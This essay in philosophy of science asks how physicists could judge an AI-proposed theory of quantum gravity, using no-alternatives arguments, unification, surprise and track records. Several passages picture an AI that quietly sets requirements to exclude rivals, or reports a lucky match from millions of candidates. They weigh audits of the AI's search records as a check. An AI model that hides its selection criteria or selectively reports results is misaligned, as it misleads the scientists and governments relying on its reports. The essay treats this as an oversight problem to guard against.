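The other possible support for A4 is the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probabilities to possibilities one has no reason to rank. Van Basshuysen thinks this rule is doubtful in general and even more doubtful here, because physicists have reasons for holding their theory but know nothing about the unknown alternatives.

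The worked case does assume indifference between the qualifying theories. If there is a 90% chance that one of them is viable, and the AI's theory and its five rivals are equally likely to be that one, each has a 15% chance. But A4 requires much less than indifference. If the AI chooses so well that its theory is 60% likely to be viable even with five rivals, A4 still holds, but the failed human search raises the theory's chance of being viable only from 66% to 70%. If the AI always chose a viable theory when there was one, and there was one as often with five rivals as with none, the failed search would add nothing. The argument is therefore most useful for theorists with mediocre judgement, and people who completely trusted a superhuman AI's judgement would not need it.

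Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. In it, ten mutually exclusive theories each have a probability of 10%. A background assumption is true if and only if one of theories 1 to 5 is right, so its probability starts at 50%. Evidence then rules out theory 1, which lowers the assumption's probability to 44%. He argues that this drop should count against theories 2 to 5, and after a further update he gives each of them 9.9%, slightly less than before their rival was ruled out.

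The calculation is unsound because it uses the same evidence twice. Ruling out theory 1 raises each of the other nine from 10% to 11.1%. The background assumption's 44% is the total for theories 2 to 5 after that rise, so its fall adds no information. He also makes an arithmetic error in the last step, where he divides by 0.9, the old probability that theory 1 is false, instead of the revised 0.911, so his nine probabilities add up to about 101%. No example of this kind could work, because ruling out one of several mutually exclusive theories can never make another less probable. By Bayes' rule, P(H2|not H1) = P(H2) / (1 − P(H1)), which is at least P(H2).

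A4 can still fail. The number of rivals depends on the requirements a theory must meet, and if only one theory meets them, the requirements may be wrong. Suppose the physicist thinks that requirements loose enough to admit six theories have a 90% chance of admitting a viable one, while requirements so strict that they admit only one have a 10% chance. The theory then has a 15% chance of being viable if it has five rivals and a 10% chance if it has none. If humans search for rivals and find none, the theory's probability of being viable falls slightly, from 14% to 13%.

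### Who decides what counts as a rival

Dawid and colleagues mostly let scientists decide when two theories are distinct, but they set two limits. Theories that make exactly the same predictions count as one, so failing to find alternatives doesn't help scientists choose between, for example, Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics. Theories that differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, also count as one, because otherwise anyone could produce a rival by changing a number.

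The no-alternatives argument can support a general theory without supporting any particular version of it. Before 2012, particle physicists were confident that some version of the Higgs mechanism was right, because they knew of no other way to account for the data. They had no such confidence in any particular version, since there might have been one Higgs particle or several, and these might have been elementary or made of smaller parts.

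Requirements are easier to abuse, as De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) show with a dispute in astronomy. The outer stars of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most cosmologists attribute this to dark matter, which nobody has detected directly. A minority defend MOND, a proposal by the physicist Mordehai Milgrom that changes the laws of motion or gravity where accelerations are very small. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reconstruct part of the case for MOND as a no-alternatives argument, even though dark matter is a well-developed rival. MOND's defenders exclude this rival by calling it unscientific. They argue that if physicists fail to find one candidate particle, they can always propose another, so nothing could refute the general idea.

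De Baerdemaeker and Dawid answer that a theory stops counting as a rival only if no imaginable data could contradict it. Dark matter is hard to refute at present because physicists know too little about it, but specific versions of it make predictions that experiments could contradict. A theory should be counted on the basis of all its consequences, including those nobody has worked out yet. They also reject a milder version of the argument, on which dark matter is scientific but its simulations don't really explain certain patterns in galaxies because they reproduce them only after much tuning. A better explanation may well emerge as the simulations improve. Similar reasoning failed in the case of supersymmetry at low energies, a theory that pairs known particles with undiscovered partners and was favoured because it would have removed some unexplained tuning in particle physics.

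To his credit, Dawid uses his own standards to criticise a no-alternatives argument he could have welcomed. But MOND's defenders published this exclusion, so astronomers could see it and others could object. An AI might exclude rivals in the same way without anyone noticing. If it required, without saying so, that any theory of quantum gravity unify all the forces, it could honestly report that it had found no rival. Suppose the physicist learns of the requirement and thinks this cuts the theory's chances to a third, from 90% to 30% with no rivals and from 15% to 5% with five. The theory then starts at 10%, and even the stronger AI's search raises that only to 20%.

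### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that the history of science gives us reason to expect unknown rivals. Scientists have often accepted a theory after eliminating every alternative they could think of, only for their successors to prefer one they had missed. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) reviews Stanford's main cases, which come from the study of heredity. Darwin thought parents' features directly caused those of their offspring, and didn't consider that both might come from a common cause, the genetic material. Francis Galton and August Weismann each missed possibilities that later biologists accepted. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious rivals to their own fundamental theories.

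The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that three individuals are not science as a whole. The scientific community of the time was small, and it corrected these oversights fairly quickly. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford's cases show at most that people are bad at noticing rival theories when they exist. They don't show that rivals usually exist, just as people's failure to spot tigers wouldn't show that tigers are always nearby. Stanford's sample was almost certain to contain missed rivals, because it consists of theories that were later replaced. Surviving theories can't be included, because nobody knows whether they have unknown rivals.

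Stanford's two possible conclusions have very different effects on the worked case. If people are bad at noticing rivals, and the problem is certainly too hard for them, a failed human search raises the theory's probability only from 30% to 31%, but a failed search by the stronger AI still raises it to 59%. If rivals nearly always exist, the chance that a theory has none is closer to the 2% used earlier, and no search helps much. Ruhmkorff's criticism therefore matters a good deal for AI, because the historical record mostly supports the first conclusion, and a more able searcher could overcome that difficulty.

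Some rivals are beyond any searcher of their time, however. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) distinguishes theories that scientists could have conceived but didn't from theories that they couldn't have. Newton's contemporaries, for example, couldn't have arrived at special relativity by thinking harder, because it drew on later work. Nineteenth-century physicists had to develop the idea of a whole class of equivalent frames of reference, and Hippolyte Fizeau had to measure the speed of light in moving water. Einstein also took from David Hume and Ernst Mach the view that physical concepts need a basis in experience. Buonocore and her co-authors use the distinction to limit Stanford's scepticism, since scientists are hardly at fault for missing theories they couldn't have conceived. But the distinction also weakens the no-alternatives argument. A search in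 1700 for rivals to Newtonian mechanics would have missed special relativity however diligent the searchers were, so their failure would have been almost no evidence that no such theory existed.

In 1989, Bas van Fraassen raised a related worry that doesn't depend on history. Scientists often infer that the best available explanation is true, but it may only be the best of a bad lot. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, examines attempts to dismiss this worry. Peter Lipton suggested comparing a theory with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén replies with an example in which someone comes home to a broken lock and scattered belongings. A burglary would explain the mess, but "there was no burglary" explains nothing because it doesn't specify what happened instead. Almost any theory, including a false one, would therefore win this kind of comparison.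 Lipton also proposed comparing the negation with a more detailed version of the theory, such as a burglary at a particular time, but this has the same problem.

Dellsén concludes that defenders of inference to the best explanation should revise it rather than dismiss the objection. One possible revision is the no-alternatives theorem, which explicitly includes the chance of a bad lot in the calculation. A failed search for alternatives can reduce that chance but not eliminate it.

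Ruhmkorff's later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, works out what follows if Stanford is right. The probability that all available theories are false should then be at least about as high as the probability of the best one, because some unknown theory is probably just as good. If evidence eliminated every other known theory, only those two possibilities would remain, so the best theory's probability couldn't rise above about 50%. Raising it further would take evidence against theories that nobody has stated, and Ruhmkorff remarks that it is hard to see how anyone could get such evidence. A failed search provides it if the searcher would probably have found a rival had one existed, which is how the stronger AI's search raises the theory's probability to 59%.

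Ruhmkorff thinks that humanity may one day have good evidence that no important alternative theories remain to be found. This evidence would consist of long stability in the sciences despite vigorous attempts to find rivals, agreement between theories in different fields, and signs that scientists would have found a rival if one existed, such as funding for unpopular approaches. Gathering it might take generations, so today's scientists may not live to see it. He asks what they should believe in the meantime.

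On one view, scientists should never go beyond their present evidence, so they should use their fundamental theories as instruments without believing them. Ruhmkorff tentatively defends a more permissive view, that either optimism or pessimism about unknown rivals is rational. He argues that selective disbelief is very hard to practise because nobody can tell which fields the problem affects. He also thinks some scientists would work less well if they thought their life's work was probably false.

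These may be good reasons for letting researchers hope, but they don't help a government that has to act on an AI's theory of the climate. If the evidence permits a wide range of credences, the government should look for a policy that does tolerably well across that range.

### What changes when an AI does the search

Ruhmkorff's list includes vigorous attempts to find rivals, which a fast AI could make in weeks rather than generations. It could also reach theories that people would never find. If it could find any rival that exists, and found none, the physicist's credence in the theory would rise to 90%, its level when there are no rivals. The remaining 10% is the chance that the requirements are wrong or that no viable theory meets them, and searching for rivals cannot remove it.

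A search's reach depends on how many distinct ideas it covers, not on how many candidates it tries. An AI may report that it has tried ten million candidates, but those that differ only in a parameter or a small detail count as the same theory. Suppose the AI covers 30% of the possible ideas and finds every rival based on one of them. If the five rivals are based on unrelated ideas, the chance of missing all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%, and the failed search raises the theory's probability to 60%. If all five are based on one unfamiliar idea, the chance of missing them is 70%, and the search raises the theory's probability only to 35%. Trying a hundred million candidates from the same 30% would change neither result.

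A language model's search may be narrow, because the model learns from what people have written and may share their background assumptions. Assumptions of this kind kept people from conceiving of special relativity in 1700. Another language model may be a poor judge of how narrow the search was, because such models tend to rate machine-written hypotheses as more novel. Human experts could judge it better by sorting a random sample of the candidates by their underlying idea and seeing how quickly new ideas stop appearing. This would show how repetitive the search was, but not which ideas it missed.

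Physicists could directly measure some of what an AI's search for alternatives misses. They could train an AI on a literature from which they had removed every trace of a known approach, such as loop quantum gravity, and see whether its search rediscovered that approach. Unlike a test in an artificial world, this would examine the search in the field where physicists need to trust it. Removing every trace would be hard, since related ideas turn up in many papers. The result would also overstate how well the AI searches, because the test can only use approaches that people have already found, and an AI that rediscovered all of them might still miss theories that no one has thought of.

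Auditors would also want to check the record of the search, including the list of candidates, the requirements that the AI applied and its reason for rejecting each serious contender. Comparing this record with the final report would reveal some hidden rivals. In the worked case, eliminating all concealment would raise the theory's probability from 43% back to 59%. A developer who infers that an AI system is safe because a long search found no failures also needs such a record.

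A second AI may share the first one's blind spots. Suppose another AI of equal ability also looks for rivals and honestly reports none. If it is a copy of the first and searches in the same way, the theory's probability stays at 59%. If the two systems' misses were completely independent, it would rise to 81%. That figure is too optimistic even for systems with different designs, because a problem that is too hard for one is probably too hard for the other. If the problem is always too hard for both or for neither, and their misses are otherwise independent, the probability rises to 70%. Reaching even 70% would require developers to give the second system different training data and methods, and to let people who doubt the theory choose the requirements that a rival has to meet.

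## Whether explaining many things at once makes a theory more credible

Physicists also trust theories for what they explain. Suppose physicists had treated the entropy of black holes and the masses of several particles as unrelated facts, and the AI's theory of quantum gravity derives them all from the same few assumptions. Explaining seemingly unrelated phenomena with one theory is called unification, and it would make the theory more believable to many physicists, even though nobody could test its predictions at the Planck energy.

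Some philosophers think that explaining phenomena just means unifying them. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a unifying theory is more likely to be viable.

### Explanation as unification

The philosopher Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science explains things by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. His example was the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Before it, physicists had to accept as separate facts how a gas's pressure varies with its volume and temperature, how fast different gases spread, and how much heat it takes to warm them. All three follow from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also apply to planets and falling bodies.

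Laws are hard to count because anyone can join two with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman therefore counted only laws that are independently acceptable, meaning roughly that people could have enough evidence to accept one without having enough to accept the other. A law about gases joined to a law about planets still counts as two, because evidence about gases supports only the law about gases.

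Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that this rule excludes too much. The gas law relating pressure, volume and temperature, taken together with the conservation of energy, explains how a gas behaves when it expands without gaining or losing heat. On Friedman's definition, two independently acceptable laws joined together can't explain anything. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, repair the definition by requiring every part of the explaining statement to contribute to the derivation. They also object that whether one law explains another shouldn't depend on what evidence anyone has, as it does under Friedman's definition. Suppose one physicist has separate evidence for two laws and for a deeper law that implies both, while a colleague has evidence only for the deeper law. The definition implies that the deeper law explains the other two for the physicist but not for the colleague.

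Kitcher's version counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is a template for a derivation, with blanks and instructions for filling them in. The best explanations belong to the system that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided the patterns strictly limit what may go in the blanks. *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* applies this account to a puzzle about flagpoles. Given the position of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, or its height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains its result. Kitcher's answer was that people already explain the sizes of objects by how the objects formed and what has happened to them since. That pattern covers flagpoles, mountains and stars. Adding a pattern that derives size from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the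 old pattern with it would lose many, because many objects cast no useful shadow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a case where this answer fails. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, so an astronomer can derive the planets' present positions from their positions next year. This derivation uses the same laws and the same kinds of premise as an ordinary prediction, so it is just as unified, but most people would deny that the future positions explain the present ones.

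Some good explanations don't unify anything. Roche and Sober give the example of a red rose and a red fire hydrant, whose shared colour is a coincidence with two separate causes. They conclude that unification can be a good guide to what to believe without being what makes something an explanation.

### Two identical strings of coin flips

*On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) makes the clearest case for treating unification as evidence. Myrvold separates two properties that often occur together. A theory has mutual-information unification if learning about one phenomenon tells people more about another when they assume the theory than when they don't. A theory has common-origin unification if it traces the phenomena to a shared source, such as a common cause. Myrvold argues that a common origin adds support only when it also makes the phenomena informative about each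 other.

In his example, someone receives two strings of ten coin flips, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. Consider three hypotheses:

- **One coin.** Somebody flipped a fair coin ten times and reported the results twice.
- **Two coins.** Somebody flipped two fair coins ten times each.
- **Lucky match.** Somebody flipped two fair coins ten times each, and the results just happened to be the same.

Any particular string of ten flips has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If there was one coin, the second string is certain to repeat the first, so this pair also has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If there were two coins, the probability is 1 in 1,024 × 1,024. The pair is 1,024 times more probable with one coin than with two. Neither string alone favours either hypothesis, so all the support comes from the match.

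Myrvold's formula separates these contributions. For evidence e1 and e2, and with L for the likelihood ratio between hypotheses h and k:

log₂ L(e1, e2) = log₂ L(e1) + log₂ L(e2) + [I(e1, e2|h) − I(e1, e2|k)]

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the two pieces of evidence reveal about each other if a hypothesis is true:

I(e1, e2|h) = log₂ [P(e1, e2|h) / (P(e1|h) × P(e2|h))]

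The logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The first two terms are the support from each piece of evidence alone, and the bracket is the support from unification. With the coins, the first two terms are 0. The mutual information is 10 for one coin and 0 for two, so the total is 10, which corresponds to a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

If someone starts out 99% sure that there were two coins rather than one, the matching strings raise the probability of one coin from 1% to 91%.

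The lucky-match hypothesis also guarantees that the second string repeats the first, so it gains the same factor of 1,024 over two coins. But its prior probability is 1,024 times lower than that of two coins, because two fair coins produce the same ten results only once in 1,024 attempts. The gain raises its probability from about 0.1% to 9%, which is level with two coins, since "two coins" and "two coins that happened to match" are the same claim once the strings have matched. Anyone can make a theory look unified by adding that the data happen to agree, but the addition lowers the theory's prior probability by the same factor that it improves the fit to the evidence.

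Astronomers faced a real version of this in 1979, when they found two images with the same spectrum, both of quasars, which are very bright and distant objects. The match would have been luck if these were two separate quasars, but it was guaranteed if the gravity of something in between had bent one quasar's light into two images. Astronomers later found a cluster of galaxies in the right place. Myrvold gives a similar account of the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Perrin listed 13 phenomena that, if atoms exist, can each be used to calculate the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The 13 values agreed, which would have been a coincidence if matter were continuous.

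The support comes from Bayes' rule alone, so physicists don't have to believe in advance that nature is simple, as Myrvold pointed out when he first proposed the account in 2003.

### Objections from Lange and Blanchard

The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2004 that the formula gives too much credit to coincidences. In 1905, Einstein proposed that light comes in small packets, or quanta, which accounted for several phenomena at once. A rival hypothesis could say that there are no quanta but that, by coincidence, light always behaves as if there were. Both hypotheses make the phenomena equally informative about each other, but Lange thinks the phenomena support Einstein's more. The coin example supports Myrvold's reply that the phenomena raise the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, and that the coincidence hypothesis ends up less probable because it started out less probable.

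Lange's other example is harder for Myrvold. A patient called Jones has an inflamed lung lining and a rash across the face. Lupus causes both, but Jones might instead have two unrelated diseases, with flu causing the inflammation and a rare condition called Bloom's syndrome causing the rash. Lupus gives the symptoms a common origin, but once a doctor assumes that Jones has lupus, seeing one symptom doesn't change the probability of the other. The unification term is therefore zero for both hypotheses, although lupus seems the better explanation.

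Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, attributes the missing advantage to the priors. Suppose that each of the three diseases affects 1 in 100 of a doctor's patients and causes its symptoms equally often. Only 1 patient in 10,000 then has both flu and Bloom's syndrome, because that hypothesis needs two independent assumptions to be true, whereas the lupus hypothesis needs one. Lupus is therefore 100 times more probable than the combination before the doctor sees any symptoms, and it remains so afterwards.

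Myrvold had already answered that this depends on how common the diseases are. If 1 patient in 10 has flu, 1 in 50 has the rash disease and 1 in 1,000 has lupus, twice as many patients have both flu and the rash disease as have lupus, so the doctor should favour the less unified diagnosis. Similarly, the ancient astronomer Ptolemy could see that a sun-centred system would tie the planets' motions together, but he thought he had strong physical evidence that the Earth doesn't move. Blanchard accepts such exceptions, since he claims only that the unified explanation is more credible when other things are equal.

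The two nearly agree on the doctor's case, where patient records supply the frequencies. But in fundamental physics, nobody knows how often forces that look separate turn out to have a common origin, so a physicist who gives unified theories a high prior can't do much to persuade a colleague who gives them a low one.

More generally, philosophers disagree about whether explaining something counts as evidence at all. Roche and Sober argue that once people know what happened, learning that a hypothesis would explain it adds no support for the hypothesis. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, replies that their argument rests on a false dichotomy and that explanatory power does have a special role. In the coin example, at least, it adds nothing. Anyone who has calculated that one coin makes the match certain would count the same fact twice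 if they gave the one-coin hypothesis extra credit for explaining the match.

People can rarely do such a calculation for a real theory. The philosopher Peter Lipton suggested using the quality of an explanation as a stand-in for probabilities they can't work out. Myrvold allows this as a rule of thumb, but it fails when a theory gives phenomena a common origin without making them informative about each other.

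### When a unified theory comes as a surprise

Blanchard's answer relies partly on giving unified theories a higher prior probability, which a sceptic can refuse to do. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, try to turn unification into evidence that could persuade the sceptic. They treat the discovery that a unified theory exists as an observation, much as Dawid's earlier work treated a failed search for rival theories.

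Their argument applies under three conditions:

1. Scientists have data from two or more distinct domains.
2. The data are so different and so complex that the scientists don't expect any single theory to cover them all.
3. The scientists find one that does.

Scientists can then infer that the viable theory, whatever it is, is unified, because that best explains why a unified theory can fit such different data. If few other unified theories fit the data, the one they have found is probably the viable one.

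A theory's content settles whether it is unified, so an ideal reasoner who knew the content could not later discover that the theory was unified. Castellani and colleagues avoid this technical problem by defining the theory as whatever a particular group of scientists comes up with. It is then an open question whether the theory will unify the data until the scientists find out.

Write U for the claim that the viable theory is unified, and s for the chance that some unified theory would fit the existing data even if U were false. A small s means that finding a unified theory is a surprise. On their assumptions:

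P(U|a unified theory is found) = P(U) / [P(U) + P(not U) × s]

In their numerical example, Castellani and colleagues set P(U) to 2/11, or about 18%, and s to 10%. Of 110 such situations, 20 would have a unified viable theory. In 9 of the other 90, a unified theory would fit the existing data anyway. A unified theory would therefore fit the data in 29 situations, and the viable theory would be unified in 20 of those, or 69%. They then allow for a small chance that the scientists have found the wrong unified theory, which lowers credence in the particular theory to 66%. If there were no surprise, so that s was 100%, credence would stay at 18%.

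Castellani and colleagues take their first historical case from William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained Kepler's third law, which relates the size of a planet's orbit to how long the planet takes to complete it. The same law explained Kepler's other two laws, about the shape of the orbit and the planet's changing speed, although nobody had seen a connection between the three laws before. Whewell thought that this unexpected agreement gave the theory "a stamp of truth". Castellani and colleagues also imagine Einstein publishing special relativity without the experiments on the speed of light that supported it. Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism rested on principles that seemed to contradict each other, so it would have been surprising that one theory could cover both.

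Their example from particle physics is the only one for which anyone has calculated s. Grand unified theories treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of a single force. In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow found that the known particles fit exactly into the groupings that such a theory requires. Only about 3.2% of comparable sets of particles would do so. A physicist who gave grand unification a 3% chance before checking should therefore raise it to 49%. That figure applies to grand unification in general, because physicists soon found other groupings that also worked. Experiments later ruled out the simplest version because protons did not decay at the rate it predicted.

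Two theories about how the Indo-European languages spread each connected the languages to another major cultural expansion. One linked the spread to farmers moving out of Anatolia, in modern Turkey, from around the sixth millennium BC, and the other to horse riders from the Eurasian steppe around 3000 BC. These connections made the theories attractive, but they were not surprising, because the evidence was so thin that a diligent scholar could expect to find some such connection whether or not it was real. Recent genetic work suggests a more complicated history without a single main cause.

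Conspiracy theories are an extreme case. Someone inventing one can add another accomplice or a forged document whenever a fact doesn't fit, so some plot will fit almost any set of facts. A believer is struck by how many odd facts a single plot explains and concludes that there must be some truth in it, but with s close to 100%, hearing the theory should make the believer no more confident than before. The believer's surprise may be sincere, but it comes from not knowing how easy such theories are to construct. Castellani and colleagues count surprise as evidence only if it rests on a good understanding of the possible theories.

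They add that accounts based on common origins, including Blanchard's, imply that a well-made conspiracy theory deserves as much credit as a good scientific theory. That seems unfair to Blanchard, who could answer that each extra accomplice is another assumption, which lowers the theory's prior probability.

Their account has its own difficulty, because s is usually a guess. They give a general reason to think it is often small, extending Dawid's argument that scientists' successful predictions suggest few rival theories. If there are few rivals, most patterns of data must fit no theory at all, and most pairs of unrelated data sets should fit no single theory. This is a good reason not to set s at 100% in general, but it gives no figure for a particular case. It also relies on the successes of theories that people devised a few at a time.

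### What a very large search does to a match

An AI can devise millions of theories. Suppose it has a million candidate structures, each of which connects one set of data to another by implying the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that a wrong structure has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, the same as guessing each answer by coin flip. Even if every structure were wrong, about 977 would match by luck. The AI could then report one of them and truthfully say that it got ten out of ten.

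The size of the search doesn't change the likelihood ratio: a match is still 1,024 times more probable if a structure is right than if it is wrong. Selection affects the prior instead. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the right structure is somewhere on the list, and no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Each of the million candidates then starts at 0.00003%, and multiplying by 1,024 raises that only to about 0.03%. Dividing the 30% among the matching structures gives the same answer.

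A physicist would be badly mistaken to give the reported structure the whole 30%, as if the AI had proposed it before seeing the second set of data. The factor of 1,024 would then raise its probability to 99.8%.

The table shows how the result changes with the length of the list. It assumes that the right structure has a 30% chance of being on the list, whatever the list's length, and that the AI reports one matching structure at random.

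| Structures tried | Lucky matches expected if all are wrong | Chance of at least one lucky match if all are wrong | Credence in the reported structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 62% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 977 | almost 100% | 0.03% |

The third column is what Castellani and colleagues call s, so their account agrees with Myrvold's here. A match is surprising after a search through ten structures but expected after a search through a million.

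An already plausible structure keeps its prior probability even if an AI tested it alongside a million others. If physicists had proposed it years earlier and given it a 5% chance, ten matching answers would raise that to 98%, whatever else the AI tested. So physicists need to judge how plausible they would have found the reported structure before the AI singled it out. That will be hard if the structure is mathematically unfamiliar and nobody had considered it.

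More detailed data can make up for a larger search. Each additional yes-or-no answer halves the number of lucky matches, and a million is about 2^20, so twenty more answers cancel the effect of trying a million structures. If the reported structure got all thirty answers right, credence in it would be back above 99%. A theory that unifies phenomena is impressive if it gets many more details right than its author could have achieved by trying alternatives.

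Auditors assessing a search for a match would have to count every version of a theory that gives different answers, because each is another chance to succeed by luck. An adjustable parameter with a thousand distinguishable settings adds as many chances as a thousand separate structures. This differs from assessing a failed search for rivals, where versions that differ only in a parameter count as one.

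Even a complete list might leave out part of the search. A language model is trained on text covering most known results in physics before it proposes anything, and that training may have steered it towards structures that fit them. Human theorists have the same problem, since they also know the data in advance, and thousands of them have tried ideas for decades without keeping count. A fairer trial would withhold one set of data from the AI until it had committed to a structure using the rest. For well-known results, that would mean training a new model without them.

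### Whose surprise counts

The requirement that surprise rest on understanding is hard to meet for people judging a superhuman AI. Suppose the physicist in the running example is astonished that one theory yields both black hole entropy and particle masses. The AI may know a general method for constructing theories that do this, most of them wrong. If so, the physicist's surprise would be no better as evidence than the conspiracy theorist's, because it would reflect only how little people know about the range of possible theories.

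A sceptical physicist could also give the theory too little credit. The physicist may suspect that a clever enough theorist could unify any set of data, while the AI knows that hardly any can be unified.

In both cases the AI's estimate of s is better than the physicist's, but relying on it means trusting the theory's author. The value of s greatly affects credence in the theory. Suppose the physicist's 30% is the prior probability that the viable theory is unified, and that the AI has found the only unified theory that fits. An s of 5% would raise credence in the theory to 90%, while an s of 80% would raise it only to 35%.

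The example of grand unified theories suggests a partial solution. Physicists could work out what share of particle sets would fit because they had agreed on a framework and could count the possibilities within it. An AI could supply a similar count with its theory by proving what fraction of the possible data would have allowed a unified theory of the same kind. People might be able to check the proof by computer even if they could never have found it. They would still have to judge whether the framework covers the theories that matter and whether the AI chose it to make the fraction look small.

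### Theories of effects that were not real

Two mistaken claims in physics give some idea of how easily theorists can explain things that never happened. In 2011, an experiment called OPERA reported that neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact with matter, had travelled faster than light. Faulty equipment, including a loose cable, had caused the result. In 2023, a team in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but other laboratories failed to confirm it. Abram (2026) recalls in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* that theorists proposed several plausible explanations for both effects before the claims were discredited. He doesn't blame them. A theorist can choose different assumptions, relax a constraint or modify a law, so there are more consistent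 theories than there are facts for them to describe.

These cases don't give a value for s, because nobody counted the theorists who tried to explain the effects and gave up. Most of the theories also tried to explain only one strange result, which is easier than explaining several unrelated ones at once. But the cases do show that a plausible explanation for an effect is weak evidence even that the effect is real. If theorists could produce one for 90% of real effects and 80% of spurious ones, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and would raise the credence that an effect is real from 30% to 33%.

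Abram proposes testing whether an AI system can construct a consistent explanation for a made-up phenomenon. The phenomenon would be surprising but not impossible, and because the test's designers invented it, the AI could not look up the answer. He regards success as a sign of real creativity, though he warns that an AI might pass with fluent nonsense that only an expert would notice.

The same test could measure how much an AI's explanations are worth as evidence. The designers would give the AI data sets from different fields, altered so that no unified theory of them could be right, and count how often it produced one anyway. That rate could be used as an estimate of s in the calculation above. An AI that did very well on Abram's test would probably have a high rate, so the more inventive it was, the less its ability to unify phenomena would count in favour of its theories. The estimate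 would also depend on the graders. Abram notes that checking whether an explanation is consistent may take a verifier at least as capable as the system that produced it. If graders rejected good but unfamiliar theories as nonsense, the rate would look too low, and physicists would then trust the AI's next unified theory too much.

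## What a record of past success shows

A physicist who can't judge a theory or the search for its rivals can still ask how often similar theories have turned out to be right. If a field's theories have usually passed their tests when they met certain conditions, a new theory that meets the same conditions will probably pass too. Dawid calls this the meta-inductive argument.

Dawid uses the record of past success to rule out the possibility that scientists failed to find rival theories only because they weren't diligent or clever enough. A lack of diligence or cleverness wouldn't explain why the theories they trusted kept passing their tests. The failed search in turn helps identify which earlier theories count as similar, namely those for which physicists had also looked for rivals and found none.

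In the example used earlier, the AI's theory has a 20% chance of having few rivals. It is 90% likely to be viable if it has few and 15% likely if it has many. If either all theories in the field have few rivals or all have many, the success of an earlier theory is evidence about the new one. In 100 situations like this one, the earlier theory would pass its test in 18 of the 20 with few rivals and in 12 of the 80 with many. Its passing therefore raises the chance that rivals are few from 20% to 60%, and credence in the new theory doubles from 30% to 60%. If human physicists then look for rivals to the new theory and find none, credence reaches 71%, compared with 40% without the earlier success. The chance that the problem was too hard for them is then 60% instead of 77%.

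Failures matter as much as successes. If the earlier theory had failed its test, credence in the new one would have dropped to 17%. One success and one failure would have left it at 26%, slightly below where it started.

### Human theories that passed and failed

Dawid's main example is the Higgs mechanism. The equations of the Standard Model have a symmetry that physicists need to get sensible predictions, and adding a mass for each particle directly to the equations breaks that symmetry. The Higgs field gives particles mass while keeping the symmetry. Other parts of the model had passed many tests, so physicists were confident enough to spend decades and billions of dollars on finding the Higgs particle.

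Peter Woit, a mathematician and long-standing critic of string theory, finds this example very hard to take seriously. In *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* (2014), he points out that before 2012 the Standard Model was a precise and exhaustively tested theory, whose tests gave a huge amount of indirect evidence for the Higgs. String theory has no comparable evidence. He adds that the Higgs had plenty of rivals, all more complicated and without evidence of their own. Dawid would count some of these rivals as versions of the same mechanism, since he says physicists trusted only the mechanism's general features.

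Woit seems to be right about the indirect evidence. The philosopher William Wolf regards the case for the Higgs as a good meta-inductive argument, but the reason he gives in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* is that without the Higgs, the Standard Model gives no mass to particles that plainly have it. Much of the data collected before 2012 therefore fitted the model only if it included something like the Higgs mechanism. That is close to ordinary evidence for the mechanism, so the track record of particle physics added little to the case for it.

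Wolf's other successes come from general relativity. Cosmologists applied a theory that had passed its tests within the solar system to the whole universe, across more than 15 orders of magnitude in distance. Einstein's 1917 model of the universe was static. In 1930, Arthur Eddington pointed out that the slightest disturbance would make such a universe expand or contract. Einstein soon gave the model up, remarking that the instability was reason enough even without Edwin Hubble's observations of receding galaxies. Einstein also doubted for a time that gravitational waves existed, and physicists did not confirm them until 2016.

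The Planck energy is about 15 orders of magnitude above the energies of the Large Hadron Collider. A leap of that size isn't hopeless in itself, but an evolving universe and gravitational waves follow from general relativity, which had already passed tests. The AI's theory is new, and none of its own predictions has passed a test.

The collider that found the Higgs particle did not find the supersymmetric particles that many theorists expected. Rovelli adds other failed predictions by string theorists, including black holes at the collider and departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre. He argues that each failure must lower credence in string theory, because a success would have raised it. He is right, but the size of the drop depends on how firmly the theory predicted the result. Suppose a physicist thinks string theory has a 30% chance of being right, and that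 the collider had a 50% chance of finding supersymmetric particles if the theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Finding none lowers the physicist's credence in the theory from 30% to 21%. If the 50% were instead 25%, credence would fall only to 29%. Rovelli calls the loss dramatic, which would be true only if string theory had firmly predicted the particles.

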